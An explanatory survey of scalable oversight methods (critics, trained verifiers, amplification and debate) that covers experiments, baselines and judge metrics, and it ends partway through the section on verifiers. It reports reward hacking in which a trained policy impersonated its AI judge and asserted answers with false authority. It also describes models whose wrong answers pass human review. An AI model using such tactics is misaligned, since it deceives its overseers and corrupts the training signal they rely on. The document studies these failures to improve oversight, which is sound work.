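# Scalable Oversight Methods Compared: Debate, Amplification, Trained Verifiers and Critics

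## What is scalable oversight, and how can it be tested?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise an AI system, with help from other AI systems, on tasks that its overseer cannot reliably check alone. Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it among the open problems of AI safety in 2016, when few systems did anything a person could not check. The problem is now common because language models write programs, proofs and research reports faster, and at greater length, than anyone can read with care. Researchers have proposed four main methods of scalable oversight. Much of the argument about them concerns evidence, because it is hard to test a method for supervising work that nobody can check.

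### Why approval stops tracking correctness

A language model first learns to predict text, and then its developers train it on feedback about its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with an AI judge. The model being trained is called the policy, and the judge is the person or model whose verdict determines whether an answer earns a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes practical weaknesses in both methods. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels fit the policy less well as it changes. AI labels are brittle, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

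Developers can live with these weaknesses while the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, described a case where the judge cannot. Someone asks an AI system for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, but does not know the science well enough to tell whether the report is right. Suppose a sixty-page report addresses whether a city should change how it treats its drinking water. The judge can see that the prose is clear, the sources exist and the conclusion sounds sensible, but she misses that a table on page 41 compares old plants with new ones, which invalidates the conclusion. A sound report and an equally well-written unsound one earn the same reward, and a sound report that includes caveats may well earn less.

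Training makes this worse. The policy produces many reports and the algorithm reinforces whatever the judge approved, so the errors that remain are the ones she misses. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI-written safety research will have this problem, with its remaining mistakes concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider a system whose confident answers pass human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. They conclude that people alone cannot oversee sufficiently powerful systems and that AI has to do part of the work. They call this "amplified oversight", which means much the same as scalable oversight.

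Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without doing the task better. It is easiest to see when an answer key exists but isn't used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller, fixed model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, and the researchers used the true answers only for measurement. The reward kept climbing, while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

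The policy had learned to insert remarks in the judge's voice, assert its answers with authority and declare awkward problems flawed. It impersonated the judge in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Anyone with the answer key could have stopped this run at its peak, but nobody has an answer key for the sixty-page report, so an overseer would see only a rising score.

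### Checking, producing and fuzzy tasks

Every method of scalable oversight relies somewhere on the fact that checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. For example, anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying. Oversight would be close to hopeless if checking were always as hard as solving. Elasky and colleagues tested this difference on programming contests and on abstract puzzles with coloured grids. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems themselves were right 76–91% of the time when judging answers. Part of that improvement is arithmetic, since a checker that approved every answer would already be right as often as the solver, but the rest reflects a real advantage of checking over solving.

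Judging an answer can also be as hard as solving the problem. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. Finding a flaw in the reasoning did not establish that the answer was wrong, because flawed reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge might have to solve the problem itself to determine whether the answer was correct.

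Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as checking a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzziness isn't always a problem. Few people could specify what makes a picture show a bus, but they judge buses perfectly well. The dangerous cases are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted on little evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A policy trained on the approval of those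 nineteenth-century physicists would have learned to write persuasively about the aether.

### The four methods

A critic is a model that points out possible errors in another model's output. It can direct the judge to page 41 of a sixty-page document, for example, so the judge doesn't have to skim it all. The judge still makes the decision and has to tell real errors from false alarms.

A trained verifier scores an answer, or each step in it, for correctness. Its score can replace the human verdict, so checking takes less human effort, but the reliability of the check then depends heavily on the verifier's training examples.

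Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones that AI assistants answer, so the overseer only has to judge pieces of manageable size. Developers often follow it with distillation, training a model to reproduce in a single step what the slower process produced.

In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are. Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it, so that the model arguing for the truth tends to win.

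These methods overlap. A debater is in effect a critic with a stake in the outcome, and someone using amplification may well ask the assistants for criticism.

### Three ways to handicap a judge

All four methods are meant to help in cases where nobody knows the right answer, so researchers cannot score them on those cases. But a question can have a definite answer and still be too hard for a particular judge. A thousand-page proof, for example, is either valid or not, and most people could not tell which. Experimenters therefore choose questions with known answers, keep the answers to themselves, and handicap the judge until she, like the official with the report, cannot reliably judge the answer alone.

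One way to handicap the judge is to withhold a text, which creates an information asymmetry. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long stories. The strong models could read the story, but the judges had to choose an answer based only on what the models argued and quoted. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to two more sets of questions and supplied a tool that checks whether a quoted passage appears in the article. An advantage of this design is that researchers can also give the same judge the text, which shows how much its accuracy could have improved.

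But a judge who can't see the text lacks facts, and a single verified quotation may settle the question, whereas the official with the water report already has every page. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, so some of that advantage probably came from retrieving evidence rather than from reasoning better about it.

In a test with a capability asymmetry, the judge is a less able model that sees the same material as the others. In the 2024 Kenton study, Gemini Pro 1.5 argued questions in mathematics, science and logic before judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 itself. The researchers thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and on these questions there was no capability gap when Pro 1.5 judged its own arguments. That left GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges for studying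 oversight. Elasky and colleagues measure the gap by reporting how many problems each partner solves alone. On the grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller in one of the programming pairs, where the figures were 67.7% and 59.0%.

A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human judge. Khan and colleagues found that human judges outperformed AI judges in every protocol they tried, so an AI judge can understate what a person would get out of the same arguments. It may also overstate it. A small model often shares its architecture and much of its training data with the model it judges, and may share its blind spots too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their 2026 experiment, but argue that their setup is close to the real one if each generation of models comes to judge the next. That argument is fair for a laboratory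 that trains its models that way, but it does not cover arrangements in which a person makes the final decision.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a test with human participants, using a fuzzy task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. GPT-3, for instance, had learned far more about illness than a layperson knows, but presumably less than a good doctor knows. Laypeople would try to get doctor-quality advice from the model, and doctors would grade the result. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups. In a reply to comments, Cotra endorsed a strict condition that the experts, and any data from them, be kept out of the training process entirely.

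Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic turned the proposal into a procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In an inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then compare it with a model they have supervised themselves. An outer loop repeats the exercise with better methods. The goal is a method that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory no experts will be available to point out mistakes.

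In their own, simpler trial, participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of them specialised. The other worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. On MMLU, people alone scored 57.2%, the assistant alone scored 65.6% at its best, and people with the assistant scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the scores were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90.0% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY. Ordinary conversation with an unreliable model therefore helped people score higher than they or the model did alone, but still well below experts. It also made them overconfident. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and when the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of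 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues list several shortcuts that limit the result. They used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that real supervisors would not have when the answers are unknown. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, above the model's best, and so could hardly count as non-experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a version closer to Cotra's original. Users steer a model towards software they can neither fully specify nor check, and an expert who took no part in the work rates how closely the result matches what they intended.

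Sandwiching works only while some people still outperform the model, and the field exists largely because of the prospect that nobody will. Cotra's working assumption was that whatever lifts laypeople to expert level stands a good chance of continuing to work beyond it. That may be true, but no sandwiching experiment can show it. A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the problem could be solved even while such experts exist, arguing that business owners have relied on lawyers to write their contracts for centuries, yet an owner who also knows the law would still usually end up with a much better contract.

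Experts can also be wrong together. In the study behind *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen experts predicted the results of A/B tests, in which real users see one of two versions of a web page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote of all fifteen got 24 out of 50. Yet they agreed with one another far more than they would have by chance, because they shared the same folk wisdom about what works. Their fifteen opinions carried about as much independent information as two. A sandwiching experiment that used these experts as graders would have credited the laypeople for learning the experts' mistake.

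Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that were solved after the model's training data ends, so that the answers depend less on the graders. These problems involve real fuzzy judgements, and later work has answered them. The newest models have the fewest such problems, so the test works best for older and weaker models.

Most of these experiments measure only whether a judge decides better, whereas the aim, as Michael said in his talk, is to train more accurate models. Kenton and colleagues stressed in 2024 that they had only prompted their models to argue and had never trained them to win, although the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only after training. The impersonation of the judge described above emerged under training, so tests that only prompt models cannot detect it.

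### Direct answering and consultancy

If a judge reaches 75% accuracy with help, the help has improved her accuracy only if she would have scored lower without it. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and decides alone. If the experiment hides a text from the judge, researchers can run this baseline twice, once without the text to set a floor and once with it to set a ceiling.

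Consultancy adds a strong model, the consultant, which argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge may question the consultant before deciding. In the usual version, the consultant must defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Kenton and colleagues intended this to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Because of the even split, a judge that always believes the consultant will score 50%, the same as a judge that guesses between two debaters, so a higher score reflects some discernment.

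Making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time whatever it argues, which is roughly how Michael described the AI judge in the Khan experiments. The judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the truth and 10% of the time when it defends a falsehood, so its average is 50%. The judge does better if the consultant argues for the answer it considers correct. In the 2024 Kenton study, the consultant picked the right answer on 84% of the text questions that came without a hidden article, so the same judge would score 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10%, or about 77%. A debate that brought the judge to 70% would beat the first consultant by twenty points and lose to the second by seven. Developers wouldn't deploy a model with orders to argue for falsehoods half the time, so they should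 care more about the second comparison when deciding whether debate is worth using. Kenton and colleagues call the even-split version a likely weak baseline.

Open consultancy, the version in which the consultant chooses freely, fixes the comparison, but its score mixes the judge's discernment with the consultant's own accuracy. A judge could score 84% in this example by approving everything, without supervising at all. The 2024 study therefore split its results by whether the consultant had chosen correctly, and found that judges were about equally convinced in both cases. It also introduced open debate, where one debater picks its side and the other has to oppose it, so that both protocols start from the same choice. Elasky and colleagues let the opponent agree if it finds the answer correct. They also run a simpler consultancy in which the judge sees the proposed answer with no further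 argument for it. Of their baselines, this is the closest to the plain AI judge of RLAIF.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge rules on 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 76 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) |
| **Answer is wrong** | 14 (false positives, FP) | 6 (true negatives, TN) |

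Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), which here is 82%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who accepted everything would score 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this objection to accuracy wherever one kind of answer dominates, as often happens in safety tests. The alternative, balanced accuracy, averages the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers. This judge recognises 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%.

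For training, the most worrying errors are the 14 wrong answers that the judge accepted. A false rejection only withholds a reward from good work, as Elasky and colleagues observe, while a false acceptance teaches the policy that flawed reasoning earns reward. They report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, which gives the rarer class equal weight. For correct answers, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 152/170 = 0.89. For wrong answers, true negatives replace true positives in the formula, giving 12/30 = 0.40. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.65. A judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on the correct answers and zero on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

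The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four cells into one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC runs from 1 for perfect verdicts through 0 for random ones to −1 for total disagreement. In the example it is (456 − 56) / 1,200, or 0.33, which suggests a much weaker judge than the 82% accuracy does. *HoarePrompt* (2025), a paper on judging whether programs are correct, prefers MCC because it stays informative when the classes are unequal and is high only if the judge does well on both. Kenton and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over the course of training, whether the judge is becoming too lenient or too harsh.

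Judges can agree with one another without being accurate. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The fifteen web experts had a kappa of 0.53 with one another but −0.03 with the real outcomes. Some comparisons of methods use agent score difference, which scores the arguing models instead of the judge and measures how much a protocol favours a truthful model over a deceptive one.

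Performance gap recovered is the fraction of the gap between a baseline score and an upper reference score that a method closes. In the mathematics experiment, the plain AI judge (the baseline) led to a peak accuracy of 72.63%, debate training to 74.74%, and training on the true answers (the upper reference) to 77.30%. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of 4.67 points, or 45%. A reader needs both the gain in points and the percentage recovered to judge the result.

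The ratio also depends heavily on its end points. In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU trial, people with the assistant closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts. They closed only 40% if the starting point is the assistant's own best score. The expert score of 90% is an estimate of how a committee of specialists would do.

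## Do AI critics help people find errors?

Critics are the simplest of the four methods, since they only add written objections to the answer that the judge reads. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a critic built at OpenAI. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory /safedir, and the model's answer checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that this left a security hole, because files in a directory with a similar name, such as /safedir-old, would also pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything more. A judge who knows some Python might well miss the security hole on her own, but with the critique she can confirm it in a minute and ignore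 the complaint about reading.

### Learning from human critiques

The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this for summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the model learned to predict what they wrote. The same model also learned to write the summaries and to predict whether a summary contained a flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

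In the main test, labellers listed as many faults as they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Labellers who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults. On model-written summaries, they found a fault 78% of the time, compared with 54% for those working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

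Labellers who list more faults with a critic's help may just be listing more false ones. To check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted objections valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra objections were about as sound as the rest. This is good evidence that the critic helped, but labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the additional faults they found were minor.

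Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different ability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest, partly because better summaries have fewer flaws. But even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, the critics did worse on those from larger models.

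For oversight, it matters whether models get better at criticising work faster than they get better at producing work that is hard to criticise. When each model criticised its own summaries, larger models were still more successful, because their critiques improved more than their summaries resisted criticism. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was a general law, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

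### Training on planted bugs

Reinforcement learning can take a critic beyond the critiques people already write, but somebody has to grade its attempts. McAleese and colleagues expected this to be hard with ordinary answers. A grader may be unable to check an obscure objection, and may not notice a serious bug that the critique missed. They therefore planted bugs, in the following steps:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
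2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside the description from step 1.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly on them.

Contractors were told to favour accurate, thorough and concise critiques, so the critic was rewarded for critiques that looked good to someone who knew where at least one bug was. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

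CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On programs with natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. Those bugs were easier to find, since a person had already noticed them.

It also invented bugs. A critique that makes more points is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

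reward-model score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate training run.

In the human-plus-critic teams, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted, edited or added to them. The teams' reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone.

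CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT's own training data. The researchers ran it on answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor found a serious fault in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates are not fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, but the result is still useful for cleaning datasets.

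One experiment checked judges' decisions against known answers and found no significant benefit from the critic. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, only one of which passed the test suite, and had twenty minutes to choose the right one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power, because they had sampled the model many times to get solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The result suggests that a critic needs computing power in proportion to the amount used to produce the answer.

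### Rewarding a critic for the author's revision

Human rankings are expensive, so many researchers have tried an automatic reward. They show the critique to the model that wrote the answer, let it revise, and reward the critic if the revision is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses only this reward. The answering model writes five revisions after each critique, and the critic's reward is the share that another model prefers to the original answer. For a critic built on a small Llama model, the share of preferred revisions rose from 70.8% to 81.1%, with ties counting half. But revisions written without any critic already scored 72.6%, so the critic is rewarded mostly for improvements the answering model would have made without it.

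The more serious problem is that such a reward does not necessarily teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with three versions of the reward on school mathematics problems, where an answer key shows whether the original answer and the revision are correct.

| Reward | What the critic earns | What the critic learned |
|---|---|---|
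| Correct revision | 1 if the revision is right, otherwise 0 | Too cautious: it protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones |
| Improvement | 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if a right one becomes wrong, otherwise 0 | Too cautious, in the same way |
| Correction bonus | 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right one stays right, otherwise 0 | Too aggressive: it fixed more wrong answers but spoiled right ones |

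In every case, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other. The improvement reward did no better than the correct-revision reward, which makes sense because the original answer's score is fixed before the critic writes anything. Subtracting that score changes the reward for every possible critique of it by the same amount.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the rewards can produce both failures. Suppose a critic cannot tell which answers are right, and 70% of them are. If it objects to a right answer, the author keeps it right 60% of the time, and if it objects to a wrong one, the author fixes it 40% of the time. Under the correct-revision reward, approving everything earns 0.70 on average and objecting to everything earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the critic learns to approve. With the correction bonus, approving earns 0.7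 × 0.2 = 0.14 and objecting earns 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.20, so it learns to object. A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would earn more under either reward, but neither directly rewards a correct verdict. A critic that always approves or always objects does not help a judge decide whether to accept an answer.

Xi and colleagues solve this by training the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. The second stage keeps that reward and adds a reward for correct revisions and a penalty for drifting far from the first-stage critic. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others.

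A critic can also judge answers correctly without giving useful feedback. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic by imitation. It correctly judged 80.6% of answers to a hard mathematics contest, but its critiques raised the answering model's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. It often reached the right verdict by flawed reasoning, and its advice was vague or repeated the question. The 80.6% may also overstate the critic's ability to judge answers. If the test answers reflected the answering model's own success rate, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time.

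The reward in RefCritic is *R*ⱼ + λ*R*ᵣ. *R*ⱼ is 1 when the critic's verdict is correct. *R*ᵣ is the share of revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer, so the critic gets no reward for prompting changes to right ones. Training on verdicts alone raised the answering model's accuracy after revision to 18.5%, and a further round with both rewards raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger answering model, most of the gain came from the verdict reward. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 55.1% after the first round and to 56.3% after the second, though on the previous year's contest the second round lowered it slightly.

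*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the answer instead of the critic, because a model that accepts every objection will also abandon right answers. The model receives a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer under criticism and 0.6 for keeping a right one. The penalty is 1.0 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. On science questions, this training raised a small model's accuracy after criticism from 38.15% to 51.49%, while rewarding only the final answer brought little improvement. The critics were templates that challenged, queried or supported the answer without any scientific content. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to check its work under pressure, but gives less evidence about whether it can use a good objection.

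Even when an answer key confirms that a revision is correct, the critique may have been poor, because a strong model can fix its mistake after a vague or irrelevant remark. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The second check matters even more for human oversight, because a person deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know what is wrong with it.

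### Critics in code review

OpenAI and Anthropic both use critics on their own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company. CriticGPT saw only a short program, whereas this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. The team wants it to make comments with a high value of

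P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The code reviewer's developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. For the automatic checks that train OpenAI's code-writing models, they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes. The best balance, which the CriticGPT work left open, seems to depend on whether a person has to read the output.

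Engineers change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. As the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. But we would expect these results if a model were somewhat worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so the gaps are worth monitoring.

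In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a more expensive system, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and check their findings before reporting them. A review takes about twenty minutes and costs $15–25 on average. Anthropic runs it on nearly every pull request, and the share that receives substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A person still has to approve each change.

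These figures are strong evidence that critics find real bugs that people would have missed. They don't show how many bugs both the critic and the engineer miss. OpenAI says that fewer changes now need repairs after release, which would be better evidence about missed bugs, but it gives no number. The figures also don't show that critics lead to better-trained models. McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test would train one model on feedback from people with a critic and another on feedback from people without one, but they judged it too expensive.

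### Evaluators who expect the model to be right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who, unlike professional engineers, had no expertise in the subject and no code to run. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers told participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

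In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The half who did not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Those who read them scored 73%, which was not a significant improvement over the other group. When the model was wrong, however, they were right significantly more often than the other group. This is the most encouraging result in the two studies, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

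The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half also received six research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. This help made no difference, as the group that received it scored 73% and the other group scored 74%.

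Both groups also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Many participants took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The guidance was also mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, according to the conference version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026).

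They also reanalysed the conversations behind Bowman and colleagues' finding that people with an assistant beat both the assistant and people alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants did best when they did not consult the model, and accuracy was lower with each further turn of conversation. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would explain some of this. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and trust the model on the rest. That strategy raises the score as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't catch the model's errors on the other questions.

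Other experiments found similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. That may be an acceptable trade-off in ordinary work, but it is a bad one in oversight, where people are there to catch those errors.

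Showing people the case against an answer seems to help them find errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters relied too much on an assistant that gave its verdict with its reasoning, and that showing two outputs with opposite verdicts appeared to reduce the problem. This fits the one benefit that Recchia and colleagues found, and it supports using critics, which supply the opposing case. But judges can also trust a critic too much and reject good answers because of flaws it invented. Reviewers working with CriticGPT deleted many of its comments, but they were programmers who could check them.

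### Finding a flaw and confirming it

A critic helps only if it finds the flaws that matter. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were worse at explaining the flaw in a summary than at recognising that the summary was flawed. This gap did not clearly close as the models grew, which suggests that even the large models detected problems they did not describe. CriticGPT, which was trained on planted bugs, learned to overlook several kinds of error that were rare among those bugs, and McAleese and colleagues did not test it on errors spread across many parts of a program. When a critic misses a flaw, the judge sees a clean review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

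The judge must also be able to confirm a flaw once a critic points it out. In one case at Anthropic, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone, though it was obvious once the critic had pointed it out. The official with the water report could also confirm the faulty table herself. But if the critic objects that the report used the wrong statistical model, she has another technical claim she can't check, much like the freelancers with their questions about surgery. Developers can train another model to check the critiques, as some have done for mathematical proofs. They can also let the author reply, which turns the exchange into a debate, although in some experiments a single critique already provided most of debate's benefit.

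## Can a trained verifier replace the human checker?

A critic speeds up human checking, but a person still has to read its objections and decide whether the answer is right. A trained verifier can make that decision instead. To build one, developers collect many answers to a given kind of question, label each answer right or wrong, and train a model to predict the label. The verifier can then score new answers. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward.

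People still check a sample of answers in advance to train the verifier. Whether that is enough depends on how closely new answers resemble the labelled ones. Using the verifier to select answers is less risky, because it only chooses among those the policy would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can push it towards answers unlike any in the verifier's training data.

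### Checking answers and checking steps

An outcome verifier estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process verifier makes a separate estimate for each step of the solution. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome verifier (or outcome reward model, ORM) computes p = ORM(q, x) for a question q and a complete response x. A process verifier (or process reward model, PRM) computes

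pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ),

which is the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the earlier steps.

Suppose the question is "A square garden has a perimeter of 16 metres. What is its area?" and a model answers as follows:

1. Each side is 16 ÷ 4 = 4 metres long.
2. The area of a square is the sum of its four sides.
3. 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, so the area is 16 square metres.

The answer is right, but only because a square with sides of 4 metres has the same number for its area and perimeter. With a perimeter of 20 metres, the same method would give 20 instead of 25. Outcome labelling checks the final 16 against the answer key and marks the whole solution correct, so the verifier trains on an example in which confusing area with perimeter is treated as correct. A person labelling the steps would mark the first as right and the second as wrong. A process verifier trained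 on such labels might give the three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90 (invented numbers), which multiply to a solution score of about 0.04.

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of verifier is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. At the time, competition problems like those in the MATH dataset were still hard for language models. People labelled the steps of solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, stopping at the first wrong step. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current version of the process verifier, so each contained at least one error the verifier had missed.

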